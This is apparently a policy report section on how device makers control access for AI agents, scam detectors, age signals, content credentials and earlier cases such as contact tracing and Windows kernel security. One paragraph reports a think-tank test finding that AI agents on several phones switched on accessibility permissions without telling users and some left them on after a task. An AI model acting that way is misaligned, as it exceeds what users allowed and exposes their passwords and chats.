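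Users were also worried. In a widely shared video, one owner of the phone found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Sacks heard from industry contacts in Beijing that regulators wanted to see how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene.

They did not keep its successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, off the market. The phone received network approval on 1 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026), and was due on sale on 16 September. ByteDance had added a protocol called SAEP, which lets an app declare which of its screens or functions are closed to automation, and it promised to respect apps that refused automation altogether (TechNode, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). The function that operates other apps was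 still in beta. Ma's *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026) reports that it used simulated taps along with tools that apps support.

Most apps apparently still refused to let an AI agent control the phone. Two days after its sale date, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that apps were "mostly not yet" allowing this.

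The app companies had good security reasons to block the first phone, and ByteDance's own retreat from financial apps supports them. Their continued refusal looks more commercial, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product bypasses advertisements. A professor at the forum that Sacks describes said, without accusing anyone of bad faith, that Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent may also have blocked calls placed by Huawei's agent a few weeks earlier. But SAEP doesn't solve every security problem, since a bank that accepts Doubao still has to know which actions came from the agent and who pays for a mistake.

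A rule that let every app refuse every agent would protect Signal's users from Recall, but it would also let a shopping app block any assistant that might send customers elsewhere. A narrower rule could let apps hide private content from all agents, including the app owner's, but require any app that admits its owner's agent to admit competitors' agents that meet the same security standard.

### Detecting scams and cloned voices in phone calls

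Criminals can now copy a relative's voice and use it to ask for money over the phone. An app that warned the victim during the call would be useful, but it would need access to the call's audio, which phones generally don't give to apps.

On Android, capturing both sides of a phone call requires a permission that Google reserves for apps built into the phone. Some developers of call recorders used the accessibility interface instead, until Google Play banned this in May 2022. On iPhones, third-party apps can block numbers and identify callers but can't access call audio. Both restrictions applied in the 2025 releases, Android 16 and iOS 26, and developers would need to check whether they still apply in each later release they support. The restrictions don't cover calls that an app carries itself over the internet, so WhatsApp could check its own calls.

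Phone makers' own apps have more access than other developers' apps. Google's Scam Detection, introduced on Pixel phones in the United States, uses a model on the phone to check calls for signs of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer. It is off by default and beeps during the call so that both people know it is on. Google says it doesn't store the audio or send it anywhere. Apple's phone app can record a call after announcing the recording, and can ask unknown callers to say why they are calling before the phone rings.

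Neither company designed these features to recognise a cloned voice. Scam Detection analyses what the caller says and doesn't run on calls from the user's contacts, so it would miss a cloned voice on a call that appeared to come from a daughter's saved number. Other companies might offer cloned-voice detection if they could get the call audio.

Some companies have tried to get call audio by other routes. In 2024 Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, offered paying Android users in the United States a scanner that checked a few seconds of a caller's voice for signs of AI. Its iPhone recorder worked by adding a Truecaller line to the call, as in a three-way conversation, which is clumsy for a victim who is already frightened. Mobile carriers have an easier route because calls pass through their networks. LG Uplus in South Korea has offered cloned-voice detection in its own calling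 app since 2025. Anyone can also put a call on speaker and pick up the audio with a second device, but room noise makes a synthetic voice harder to recognise.

### Privacy, malware and favouritism

Restrictions on call audio prevent much more harm than they cause. If any app could request access to calls, many would, and some users would agree without reading the request. The other person on the call would have no say. Stalkers and thieves would benefit more from this access than makers of scam detectors.

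Sacks reports that the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested AI agents on six smartphones and found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without telling users. With these permissions, an agent could read bank passwords and chats and press buttons. Some of the phones turned the access off after the task, but others left it on after hailing a taxi. These phones came from established manufacturers, so it would be unwise to expect every unknown developer to do better. Stability matters less for screen access than in the Windows kernel, where one faulty security product can crash the whole computer.

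None of this justifies weaker limits on the platform's own AI. Recall took screenshots of other companies' apps unless those companies found a way to block it. Gemini can operate Android apps whose makers never built an interface for it, and ZTE gave Doubao similar power through a permission unavailable to ordinary developers. Users may want all of these features, but a competitor with a safer product can't offer them on the same terms.

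Microsoft is somewhat more open. It lets outside agents use its containers and has built an interface for them to appear on the Windows taskbar, though Microsoft's own research agent was among the first to use it, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026).

To tell caution from favouritism, a regulator can check whether the maker's own product shows the same prompts, leaves the same logs and respects the same refusals as everyone else's, and whether the maker considered giving narrower access. For calls, the operating system could run a detector chosen by the user, cut it off from storage and the internet, and let it produce only a warning, so that its developer never receives the audio. Privacy alone would then no longer be a reason to refuse, though Apple and Google would have to build and maintain this system, and a bad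 detector could still frighten people with false alarms.

### If the platform refuses access

A developer's best alternative is usually to seek cooperation from the makers of the few apps that matter most. A tool that checks payments may need only two or three banks to send it transactions before they go through, and a bank can enforce a delay, which a screen-reading tool cannot. App makers may want something in return. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by Singapore Management University, where he teaches, suggested that agents could pay for access or share revenue.

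An agent can also work on a computer separate from the user's. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents gives each agent a Windows PC in the cloud with its own identity and permissions, which is useful for older programs that offer no named actions. If the agent causes a problem, the company can delete that PC without affecting anyone's laptop. This suits office work better than personal errands, because the user's files and passwords have to move to the cloud and apps that block bots may also block the agent.

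Companies that manage their employees' devices can grant permissions that home users are unlikely to find, so a developer of monitoring software may do better selling to those companies first. On other devices, the developer can often use the accessibility interface instead, but the platform vendor can withdraw access with one policy change, and apps that block agents may also lock out blind users.

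If none of these routes works, the developer can still supervise its own agent inside its own app by requiring confirmation before each payment and limiting the amount. It should tell customers that the tool can't monitor other agents on the same device, because people who overestimate their protection may take fewer precautions. For example, a family that believes its phone checks every call for cloned voices may be easier to defraud because they don't think they need to hang up and call back.

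## Age signals, parental controls and content labels from device makers

The text an AI chatbot receives rarely shows whether a child typed it. The child's phone may hold better information if a parent entered a birth date when setting it up. A phone can also sign a record that its camera took a picture, which helps people tell photographs from AI-generated images. AI developers and online platforms could use both kinds of information, but they depend on device makers to supply it.

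### How an age signal reaches a chatbot

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also called AB 1043, will require operating systems to pass on users' age ranges from 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and a second law, AB 1856, amended it in September 2026. Under the amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), the signal goes through five steps:

1. An adult sets up a phone or computer and enters the age or birth date of its main user.
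2. The operating system places that user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app must ask the operating system or the app store for the bracket.
4. The app receives the bracket but not the birth date.
5. The law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The rules for how chatbots must treat a 14-year-old come from laws other than AB 1043, and many apply only if the company knows that the user is a child. A company that receives an age signal can no longer avoid those rules by not asking the user's age. One such rule, in force in California since January 2026, requires companion chatbots (those that simulate a relationship) to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. In September 2026 Newsom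 also signed a law requiring AI companies to have guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

Some developers already estimate users' ages themselves. OpenAI began doing so in ChatGPT in January 2026, using account details and patterns of use. Users who seem to be under 18 get a version with less graphic violence and no sexual role-play, and adults placed in it by mistake can prove their age. Under AB 1043, the device's signal takes priority unless the developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own. A statistical guess that someone is 15 may not meet that standard. But the act doesn't appear to stop a developer from making the safer choice and giving teenage settings to anyone it suspects is a child.

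Legislators considered extending the act to browsers and websites, then dropped the idea. A chatbot's developer therefore receives no age signal for a child who uses only the website. If the child also has the app, the law treats the developer as knowing the child's age when the child logs in to the website from the same device.

Operating system makers have until 1 July 2027 to let adults enter an age on devices set up before 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that comply in good faith are not liable for a wrong age signal. AB 1856 exempts open-source operating systems, but Windows, macOS, iOS and Android remain covered, according to Biometric Update's *US age assurance enters implementation phase as courts, lawmakers refine rules*.

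### What Apple and Google send to apps

Both companies had built age interfaces before the California law was due to apply. An iPhone app can specify up to three ages, and the phone reports which of the resulting ranges the user falls into. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the example of an app that specifies 13, 15 and 18 and receives one of four results: under 13, 13 to 14, 15 to 17, or adult. The user sees a message explaining the request and can normally decline. Apple's *Declared Age Range* explains that a parent of a child in a family group can choose to share the child's range always, never, or only after being asked each time.

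Google's default age ranges match the brackets California's act requires. A developer can replace them with up to three minimum ages of its own, but a developer that set only a minimum of 15 could no longer tell those brackets apart.

Google's *Understand age signals responses* also describes four levels of evidence for an age:

- **Tier A:** the user stated it, and Google may or may not have confirmed it.
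- **Tier B:** a parent or guardian manages it.
- **Tier C:** Google assessed it with one method, such as a credit card, a selfie or an identity document.
- **Tier D:** Google checked a government document together with a selfie, or a digital ID.

Google returns the top two tiers only where the law makes age verification mandatory. Elsewhere, an adult who verifies their age with a digital ID and shares it appears as Tier A, the same tier as someone who entered a false birthday. California doesn't require verification, so apps there will presumably have trouble telling which ages have been verified.

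Coverage is also incomplete. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* reported in July 2026 that signals were available in Brazil and, in Texas, for eligible users who had created their accounts after 28 May. The post *Age assurance in Texas* on Apple's developer forum describes test users there who could refuse to share their age range, although Apple's documentation said they couldn't. This is one developer's report, but it is a good reason to test the interface with real accounts. Apple tells developers that they alone are responsible for complying with the law.

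### The app-store laws of Utah and Texas

Utah and Texas go further than California by requiring app stores to verify ages and get parents' consent.

**Three state laws on age information from devices and app stores**

| | California | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company learns the age | An adult states it at set-up | The app store verifies it | The app store verifies it |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for minors | Required for each download or purchase by a minor |
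| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2027 | 6 May 2027 | 1 January 2026 on paper; enforceable since late May 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Parents, through lawsuits | Attorney general, with some private lawsuits |

Texas does not let parents approve all of a child's downloads at once, according to Mondaq's *Back On The App-eal* (2026). If an app later changes significantly, for example by collecting new kinds of data, the store must ask the parent again. A chatbot developer that changes its product every few weeks would need to work out which updates are significant enough to require new approval.

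Utah's law also covers many apps that come with the phone, including browsers and messaging apps. It exempts core operating system functions, so whether it covers a built-in AI assistant may depend on whether the assistant counts as an app or as part of the system. Parents can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*.

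The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that includes Apple and Google, dropped its challenge to Utah's app store law in April 2026 after the state removed the attorney general's power to enforce it. Mondaq's *Effort To Invalidate Original Utah App Store Act Voluntarily Dismissed* warns that companies may now have to wait for a parent to sue before they can contest the law. Louisiana and Alabama have passed similar laws, according to FPF's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

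In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's app age verification law, comparing it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager enters. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce the law from late May while the appeal continued. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without giving reasons (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

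Judge Pitman treated the law as a restriction on access to speech and applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. The Fifth Circuit instead viewed downloading an app as a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. It concluded that a more lenient test applied and that Texas would probably pass it, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Age Verification / Parental Consent Requirements for App Stores Likely Constitutional* (2026). This reasoning is more convincing for a game that sells virtual coins than for a news app or a chatbot that a teenager uses to look things up.

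Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Hints Texas App Age-Check Law Needs More Review* that the appeals judges asked at an August hearing whether Pitman should have examined the law "provision by provision". That approach could leave the age checks in place even if the consent rules failed. A developer should therefore build its handling of age signals and consent separately.

### Privacy, false ages and shared devices

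Critics of California's law disagree about whether it requires too little proof of age or will lead to too much. Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* (2026) points out that a 15-year-old can claim to be 18. EFF, a digital-rights group, fears that fines will push device makers to demand identity documents or facial scans, even though the law requires neither.

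*Age verification signals* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defends the compromise by comparing it with the alternatives. Asking for a birth date in every app is easy to evade, users would have to send identity documents to dozens of companies, and age estimates are least reliable around the ages that matter most. Having a parent enter the child's age once, before handing over the phone, avoids most of these problems, but it does little for a teenager who sets up their own phone.

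EFF's prediction is weaker for California alone, because the law protects companies that pass on a wrong age in good faith. But Apple and Google already have to verify ages in Texas, and they might find it simpler to use one system everywhere. The age brackets can also reveal a user's birthday, because the developer of an app that someone opens daily can see when the signal changes from "13 to 15" to "16 to 17". The act limits what developers may do with the signal, but they can still receive this information.

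Shared devices are harder to deal with. When Newsom signed AB 1043, he asked legislators to address streaming and gaming accounts that families share. In response, AB 1856 tied the signal to a device's primary user and let developers rely on what a parent has told them about a child's profile. That works for a streaming service with a separate profile for each child, but most chatbots have no such profiles, so a ten-year-old who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult. Developers still need to watch for signs in the conversation that the user is a child.

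The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to have app stores block minors from their apps. The committee refused, because any company that found child-safety rules inconvenient could then exclude children. Utah allows such requests. For a companion chatbot with a poor safety record, a block may well be better than a teenage mode, but for a homework tutor it would mostly deprive children of something useful.

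### When Apple removed parental-control apps

An early version of AB 1043 also covered parental controls, but the state Senate removed those provisions, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Device makers therefore still decide most of what an independent parental-control app can do. In 2019, Apple used that power against much of the industry.

Apple added its own tool, Screen Time, to the iPhone in September 2018. The following April, the *New York Times* found that over the past year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for limiting screen time or supervising children. Apple replied that several of them used mobile device management, a technology that lets companies control their employees' phones. This technology could give an app's developer access to a child's location, browsing history and email accounts.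 The developers answered that Apple had approved their apps for years and objected only once it had a competing product. Two of them, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission.

In June 2019 Apple partly reversed its decision and allowed parental-control apps to use device management in limited cases if they didn't sell or share the data. Two years later it announced an official interface for these apps, which arrived with iOS 15. A parent authorises an app, which can then block other apps or limit the time a child spends on them. The phone gives the developer coded tokens instead of the names of the apps the child uses, so the developer can enforce a limit without learning which apps it applies to.

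Apple's privacy concern was reasonable, and the later interface is much safer than device management. But the interface also shows that Apple could have offered narrower access before it removed the apps. Families went without some of these tools for months, and developers still need Apple's approval to publish an app that uses the interface.

AB 1043 would give developers slightly more protection today. It requires operating system makers to restrict their own apps at least as much as other developers' apps, and bars them from using data collected under the act to compete unfairly. But these rules cover age signals, so they probably wouldn't have prevented the 2019 removals.

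A third-party app that uses Apple's interface can block a chatbot or restrict it to 30 minutes a day, but it can't read the conversation or turn on the chatbot's teenage settings. Only the chatbot's developer can offer those controls. OpenAI has done so since September 2025 by letting parents link their account to a teenager's.

### How a camera signs a picture

Content labels depend on a longer chain of companies. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and several camera makers. Its labels, called Content Credentials, work like this:

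1. The maker of a camera or phone stores a signing key in protected hardware, much like the keys in AI chips, and obtains a certificate for it.
2. When someone takes a picture, the device computes a hash of the image and signs it together with details such as the time and the type of device.
3. If the photographer edits the picture in compatible software, the program adds a signed record of the changes and links it to the original. An image generator can instead sign a statement that AI made the picture.
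4. When someone uploads the file, the platform can check the signatures and certificates and show viewers a label. It can also discard the record, which often happens when software shrinks or converts an image.

Changing the picture without updating the record breaks the match with the hash. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Sony has tried to address this by recording depth information, which can show that the subject was flat.

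Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken. When combining several exposures, the camera could use an existing file without a credential as one of them. Horshack combined such a file with a nearly black new exposure, and the camera signed the result. The method also worked with an AI-generated image converted to Nikon's file format.

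Nikon suspended the service in September and announced that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Revocation was the right response, since nobody could easily tell true signatures from false ones, but it also took away the proof for honest photographers' pictures. News organisations that rely on credentials should keep the original files and other evidence of where a picture came from.

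### Whether platforms show the labels

In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported a test of 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms. The platforms labelled only 30% of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own generators. The *Washington Post* ran a smaller test that month, uploading a Sora video that carried Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in its description.

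Indicator's test better shows how often labels appear, because it used many posts and generators. The *Post* tested only one video, but its result is better evidence about credentials because the file definitely contained one. Platforms may have improved since then, but both tests suggest that adding more signing keys to cameras would achieve little unless platforms also changed how they handle uploads.

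California's AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, tries to fix both ends of the chain. It amended the state's AI Transparency Act and set these dates:

- **2 August 2026:** companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden disclosures in the output and offer a free detection tool. The original date was 1 January 2026.
- **1 January 2027:** social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, tell users when it shows that content came from AI or a camera, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it out, as far as this is technically feasible.
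- **1 January 2028:** makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must give users the option of a hidden label and turn it on by default, again as far as feasible. It names the manufacturer and device and gives the time of recording. The duty covers only devices first produced for sale in California from that date.

The feasibility exception could weaken the platform duty if platforms argue that they have to compress uploads and that compression destroys the record. That would be a poor excuse, because a platform can read the record first and attach a new signed one to the compressed file. Regulators could say early on that compression does not qualify for the exception.

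Device makers' labels will spread slowly, since people keep phones for years and the rule doesn't cover models already on sale. Until most cameras sign their pictures, viewers can learn very little from a missing label. The picture may come from an old phone or a generator that never adds labels, or a platform may have stripped the label. People used to seeing "made with AI" on some pictures may wrongly assume that the rest are real. Supporters of the standard reply that credentials are meant to let honest photographers prove where a picture came from, not to expose every fake. This is a fair defence if platforms also avoid presenting unlabelled pictures as checked.

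Photographers also object on privacy grounds, because a signed record could help a government identify whoever filmed a protest. C2PA doesn't require a name or location, and Google's Pixel 10 uses a different key for each picture so that outsiders can't link two photographs to the same phone. AB 853 distinguishes data about the device from data that could identify its user, and requires platforms to display only the first kind. It is still safer for someone in danger to turn the label off before filming, since even an exact time can help investigators who have other footage of the same street.

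## Winning cooperation through partner programmes and agreements

California passed a law requiring device makers to share users' age ranges. In four cases outside AI, vendors opened a privileged layer to others even though no law specified the feature. Apple and Google helped health authorities trace contacts through phones. Microsoft gave security companies ways to work with the core of Windows, and it signs the code that lets Linux start on most PCs. Makers of scanners and image software built in a banknote detector that central banks supplied.

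### Contact tracing on phones

In spring 2020 many governments wanted an app that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running such an app exchange short Bluetooth signals and record which other phones were nearby. When a user tests positive, the system alerts the owners of those phones.

Britain's National Health Service first built a virus-tracing app that matched contacts on a central server, which would have given epidemiologists more data. The app had to keep exchanging signals while the phone was in a pocket, but Apple restricts how other companies' apps use Bluetooth in the background. In tests, the app registered about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, according to BBC News' *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*. Apple and Google's own system registered 99% of both.

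Matt Hancock, the health secretary, complained publicly that Apple wouldn't change its restriction. Apple and Google instead offered every government the same interface, exposure notification, which they announced in April 2020 and released about six weeks later. It worked in the background on iPhones and Android phones, but the phones did the matching, so no authority received a list of who had met whom.

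The terms Google (2020) set in May generally allowed one app per country, which a public health authority had to endorse. The app could not request the phone's location, demand personal data in return for alerts, or help enforce quarantine. Apple's *Exposure Notification Addendum* also limited access to governments and developers they had approved. Apple enforced this with an entitlement, a digital permission an app needs to use the interface.

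US state attorneys general wanted Apple to be stricter and asked it to remove any tracing app not linked to a health authority, hospital or university. Apple (2020) replied that its staff confirmed each government's endorsement in writing or by phone. It had also rejected an app with two government endorsements because the developer had added advertisements, then approved it again a week later once the advertisements were gone.

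Britain switched to the Apple-Google interface on 18 June 2020, although the interface was poor at judging distance. In some tests it couldn't distinguish a phone in a pocket 1 metre away from one in a hand 3 metres away. In *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, the UK government promised to share with the two companies Britain's work on measuring distance. The new app, launched in England and Wales on 24 September, combined the companies' interface with British software for interpreting the Bluetooth signals.

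Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated how many infections the new app prevented by the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, and it sent 1.7 million alerts. The researchers made two estimates:

- **284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.** This came from a model that combined the number of alerts, the share of alerted people who later tested positive (about 6%), the timing of the alerts and how well people quarantined. The range shows how the answer changed under different assumptions.
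- **594,000 cases averted, with a 95% confidence interval of 317,000 to 914,000.** This came from comparing neighbouring local authorities that had similar case rates before the launch but different levels of app use.

About 1.9 million cases were recorded in the same period. The higher estimate may be too high, because the app wasn't assigned to areas at random and places with more users may also have been more careful in other ways. The lower estimate would be too low if people kept their distance because they knew the app was running. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure was probably between the two.

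A change to the app's settings provides some further evidence. From 29 October the app sent 2.9 times as many alerts per case, and its estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023). The model would show a larger effect whenever alerts increased, so the comparison between areas is the more useful check. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases in its first year, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million. Both research teams included staff from Zühlke Engineering, which helped to build the app. The limits on data collection also made the app harder to evaluate, because researchers had only anonymous totals and couldn't follow what individual users did after an alert.

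Apple and Google kept control after the launch. Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* that in April 2021 they blocked an update to the NHS Covid app that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had visited. Users could have refused, but the terms banned collecting location data even with consent. According to Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?*, Scotland had a similar check-in system that complied with the rules and ran in a separate app.

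The two companies may well have been right that people would trust an app more if it couldn't record their movements. But they were deciding a question of public health policy for an elected government, and Google's special terms for the service included no way to appeal.

### Security software and the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Code that runs there can monitor and block almost everything else on the computer. This is useful for catching malware, but a mistake in that code can crash the whole machine.

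In 2006 Microsoft was preparing to release Windows Vista with PatchGuard, which stops other companies' software from altering the kernel. Symantec and McAfee, two large security companies, complained that it would disable some of their intrusion-detection tools, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Meeting with Security ISVs over Vista Kernel*. Microsoft had recently started selling security software itself, so its rivals suspected it of using PatchGuard to weaken them. InformationWeek's *McAfee, Symantec Hit Back Against Changes To Windows* reported that they had raised the matter with the US Justice Department and the European Commission but had not filed formal antitrust complaints. McAfee also bought a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*.

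That October, after talks with the Commission, Microsoft promised new interfaces that would let security products get information from the kernel, according to CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*. It still refused to let other companies modify the kernel. A Microsoft executive quoted by Computerwoche defined access as "access through documented supported APIs", meaning interfaces that Microsoft designs and maintains. Symantec and McAfee then complained that Microsoft had given them neither details nor a date.

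Microsoft made a firmer promise three years later, while the Commission was investigating whether it gave competitors enough technical information. Without admitting any abuse, Microsoft (2009) agreed in an undertaking of 16 December 2009 that other companies' products could work with Windows "on an equal footing" with its own. One clause required Microsoft to document any Windows interface that its own security products used and make it available to competitors, as Vumetric's *EU gave CrowdStrike the keys to the Windows kernel, claims Microsoft* (2024) recounts. The Commission said it would monitor the results, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2009). Microsoft (2009) also announced legally binding warranties for other companies, so they would not have to depend entirely on the Commission.

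On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the data its software uses to recognise attacks. The update triggered an error in CrowdStrike's kernel code that made computers crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Many of the affected devices belonged to hospitals, airlines and other essential services.

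A Microsoft spokesperson cited the 2009 undertaking to explain why Windows protected its kernel less strictly than Apple did. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the clause required equal access rather than kernel access. Microsoft could have moved its own security software out of the kernel and offered everyone the same safer interface. It had a commercial reason not to do so alone, since its product might then have detected fewer attacks than competing products that stayed in the kernel.

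After the failure, Microsoft began building that safer interface. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported that Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 and planned a private preview for July 2025, open only to members of its antivirus partner programme. An ESET executive quoted in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* said members have to meet requirements for documentation and reliability.

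The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the failure. Security products can now run as ordinary programs outside the kernel. Windows notifies them of activity involving files, running programs, the registry (its settings database) and other system objects, and blocks an action at a product's request. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the computer if a product causes trouble at startup.

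Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will use the platform. Bitdefender Antivirus Free and Sophos Endpoint are due by the end of 2026. The other six, including a preview version of Microsoft's Defender, are due in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, so the company may keep some code in the kernel. Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out. It is too early to measure whether the platform prevents crashes or whether products that use it miss more attacks.

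IlSoftware.it also warns that security companies will depend more on a component that Microsoft runs. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft vice president David Weston acknowledged that "we compete with the vendors" but argued that Microsoft benefits when they succeed. Microsoft's interests and the vendors' can still conflict. According to ITWeb's *Why you still need antivirus*, Microsoft published a post in April 2026 suggesting that Defender was enough for everyday risks, then removed the post in June after criticism from the security industry.

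### Starting Linux with Microsoft's keys

When a PC starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks the signature on the first program it loads, so that malware can't take over before the operating system is running. Most PCs trust Microsoft's signing certificates. Without an arrangement with Microsoft, Linux would not start on these machines unless the owner added a new key or turned Secure Boot off.

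Microsoft therefore signs a small program called shim for organisations that distribute Linux. The process has several steps:

1. A distributor such as Red Hat builds its own version of shim, with its public key inside.
2. Volunteers from the Linux community examine the code in public, in a group called shim-review. Microsoft requires their approval before it will sign.
3. The distributor submits shim to Microsoft, which makes the final decision and signs it.
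4. When the PC starts, its firmware checks Microsoft's signature on shim. Shim then checks the next program using the distributor's key.

A Linux distributor such as Red Hat can release a new kernel every week without asking Microsoft, because it signs the kernel with its own key. It needs a new signature from Microsoft only when it changes shim.

Microsoft does not fully control the PC. The firmware security company Eclypsium explains that the computer's maker, such as Dell or Lenovo, owns the top Secure Boot key, called the platform key. Owners of most PCs can also add keys or switch Secure Boot off.

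The 2011 certificate that Microsoft used to sign shim expired in June 2026. LWN, a Linux news site, had warned in 2025 that old installation media would stop working after a certificate expired. But according to Zaidi's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*, PC firmware has no reliable clock when it starts and doesn't check expiry dates. Red Hat (2026) told customers that the expiry would prevent Microsoft from signing new programs with the old key but wouldn't stop existing systems from starting.

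Microsoft prepared for the change by signing shim with both its 2011 key and a new 2023 key from October 2025, Red Hat reports. This gave distributors about eight months before the certificate expired on 27 June to release versions that would start on both old and new machines. Red Hat had done so for all its supported systems by 10 June, according to its *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*. In July AlmaLinux (2026), another distributor, confirmed that existing systems started "exactly as before".

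The remaining problem is that a version of shim that Microsoft signs only with the new key won't start on PCs that don't yet trust the 2023 certificate. Microsoft can add the certificate through Windows Update on many PCs, but a machine that runs only Linux may need an update from its maker, and makers often stop supporting older models. There is no public count of the computers affected.

Microsoft can also change which startup programs a PC will run. In August 2024 a Windows update meant to block insecure startup programs stopped Linux from starting on some computers that had both systems. The volunteers in shim-review couldn't prevent this, because they check programs before Microsoft signs them and don't control what Microsoft blocks later. A distributor whose request fails can fix the problem and apply again, but no independent body can overrule Microsoft.

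### Banknote detection in scanners and image software

Cheap scanners and colour printers made it easier to counterfeit money at home. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a system to prevent this, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. The Deterrence Group now has 36 members, all central banks or authorities that print banknotes.

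Its Counterfeit Deterrence System uses a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the banknote's artwork. The American company Digimarc supplies the watermark technology under a contract with the central banks that runs until the end of 2029, Currency News reports. Equipment or software that recognises the pattern stops the copying and alerts the user.

The central banks gave manufacturers the detection code for free. Adobe included it in Photoshop CS in October 2003, but the public learned this only in January 2004, when users found that the program wouldn't open images of banknotes. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman told Route Fifty that confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many companies used the code (*Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, 2004). Adobe said at the time that it didn't know how the code worked.

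Manufacturers joined voluntarily and had little to lose. They didn't have to develop the detector, and few customers choose a scanner for its ability to copy money. A company that refused would also have risked bad publicity if counterfeiters used its products.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much counterfeiting the system prevents. Central banks added other security features to their notes during the same years, so a fall in counterfeiting wouldn't by itself show that the detector worked. Central banks could get better evidence by comparing fakes made on home equipment from notes with and without the watermark. Because the list of participating companies is secret, outsiders also can't work out how many scanners contain the detector.

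The system probably stops casual copying better than organised counterfeiting, because some image programs don't include the detector and professional printers have other equipment. The detector can also block lawful uses, since many countries allow people to reproduce banknotes for art, education or advertising under certain conditions. If Photoshop refuses an image, the user can ask a central bank for help or use another program, but has no formal right to have the block removed.

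### Motives, oversight and appeals

**Four cases in which vendors opened or used a privileged layer**

| Case | Vendor's likely motive | Outside oversight | Right of appeal | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | Help in a pandemic while protecting users' privacy | Health authorities oversaw the apps but not the companies' terms | None in Google's special terms | 284,000 or 594,000 cases averted in about three months, depending on the method |
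| Windows security software | Avoid an antitrust case; later, avoid another mass crash | The European Commission monitored the 2009 undertaking | Complaint to the Commission, or a claim under Microsoft's warranties | None yet for the new platform |
| Starting Linux | Make Secure Boot acceptable to Linux users | Public review by Linux volunteers | A new application, but no independent appeal | Existing systems kept working after the 2026 expiry |
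| Banknote detection | Avoid helping counterfeiters, at little cost | Central banks control the detector, mostly in secret | None for users | None published |

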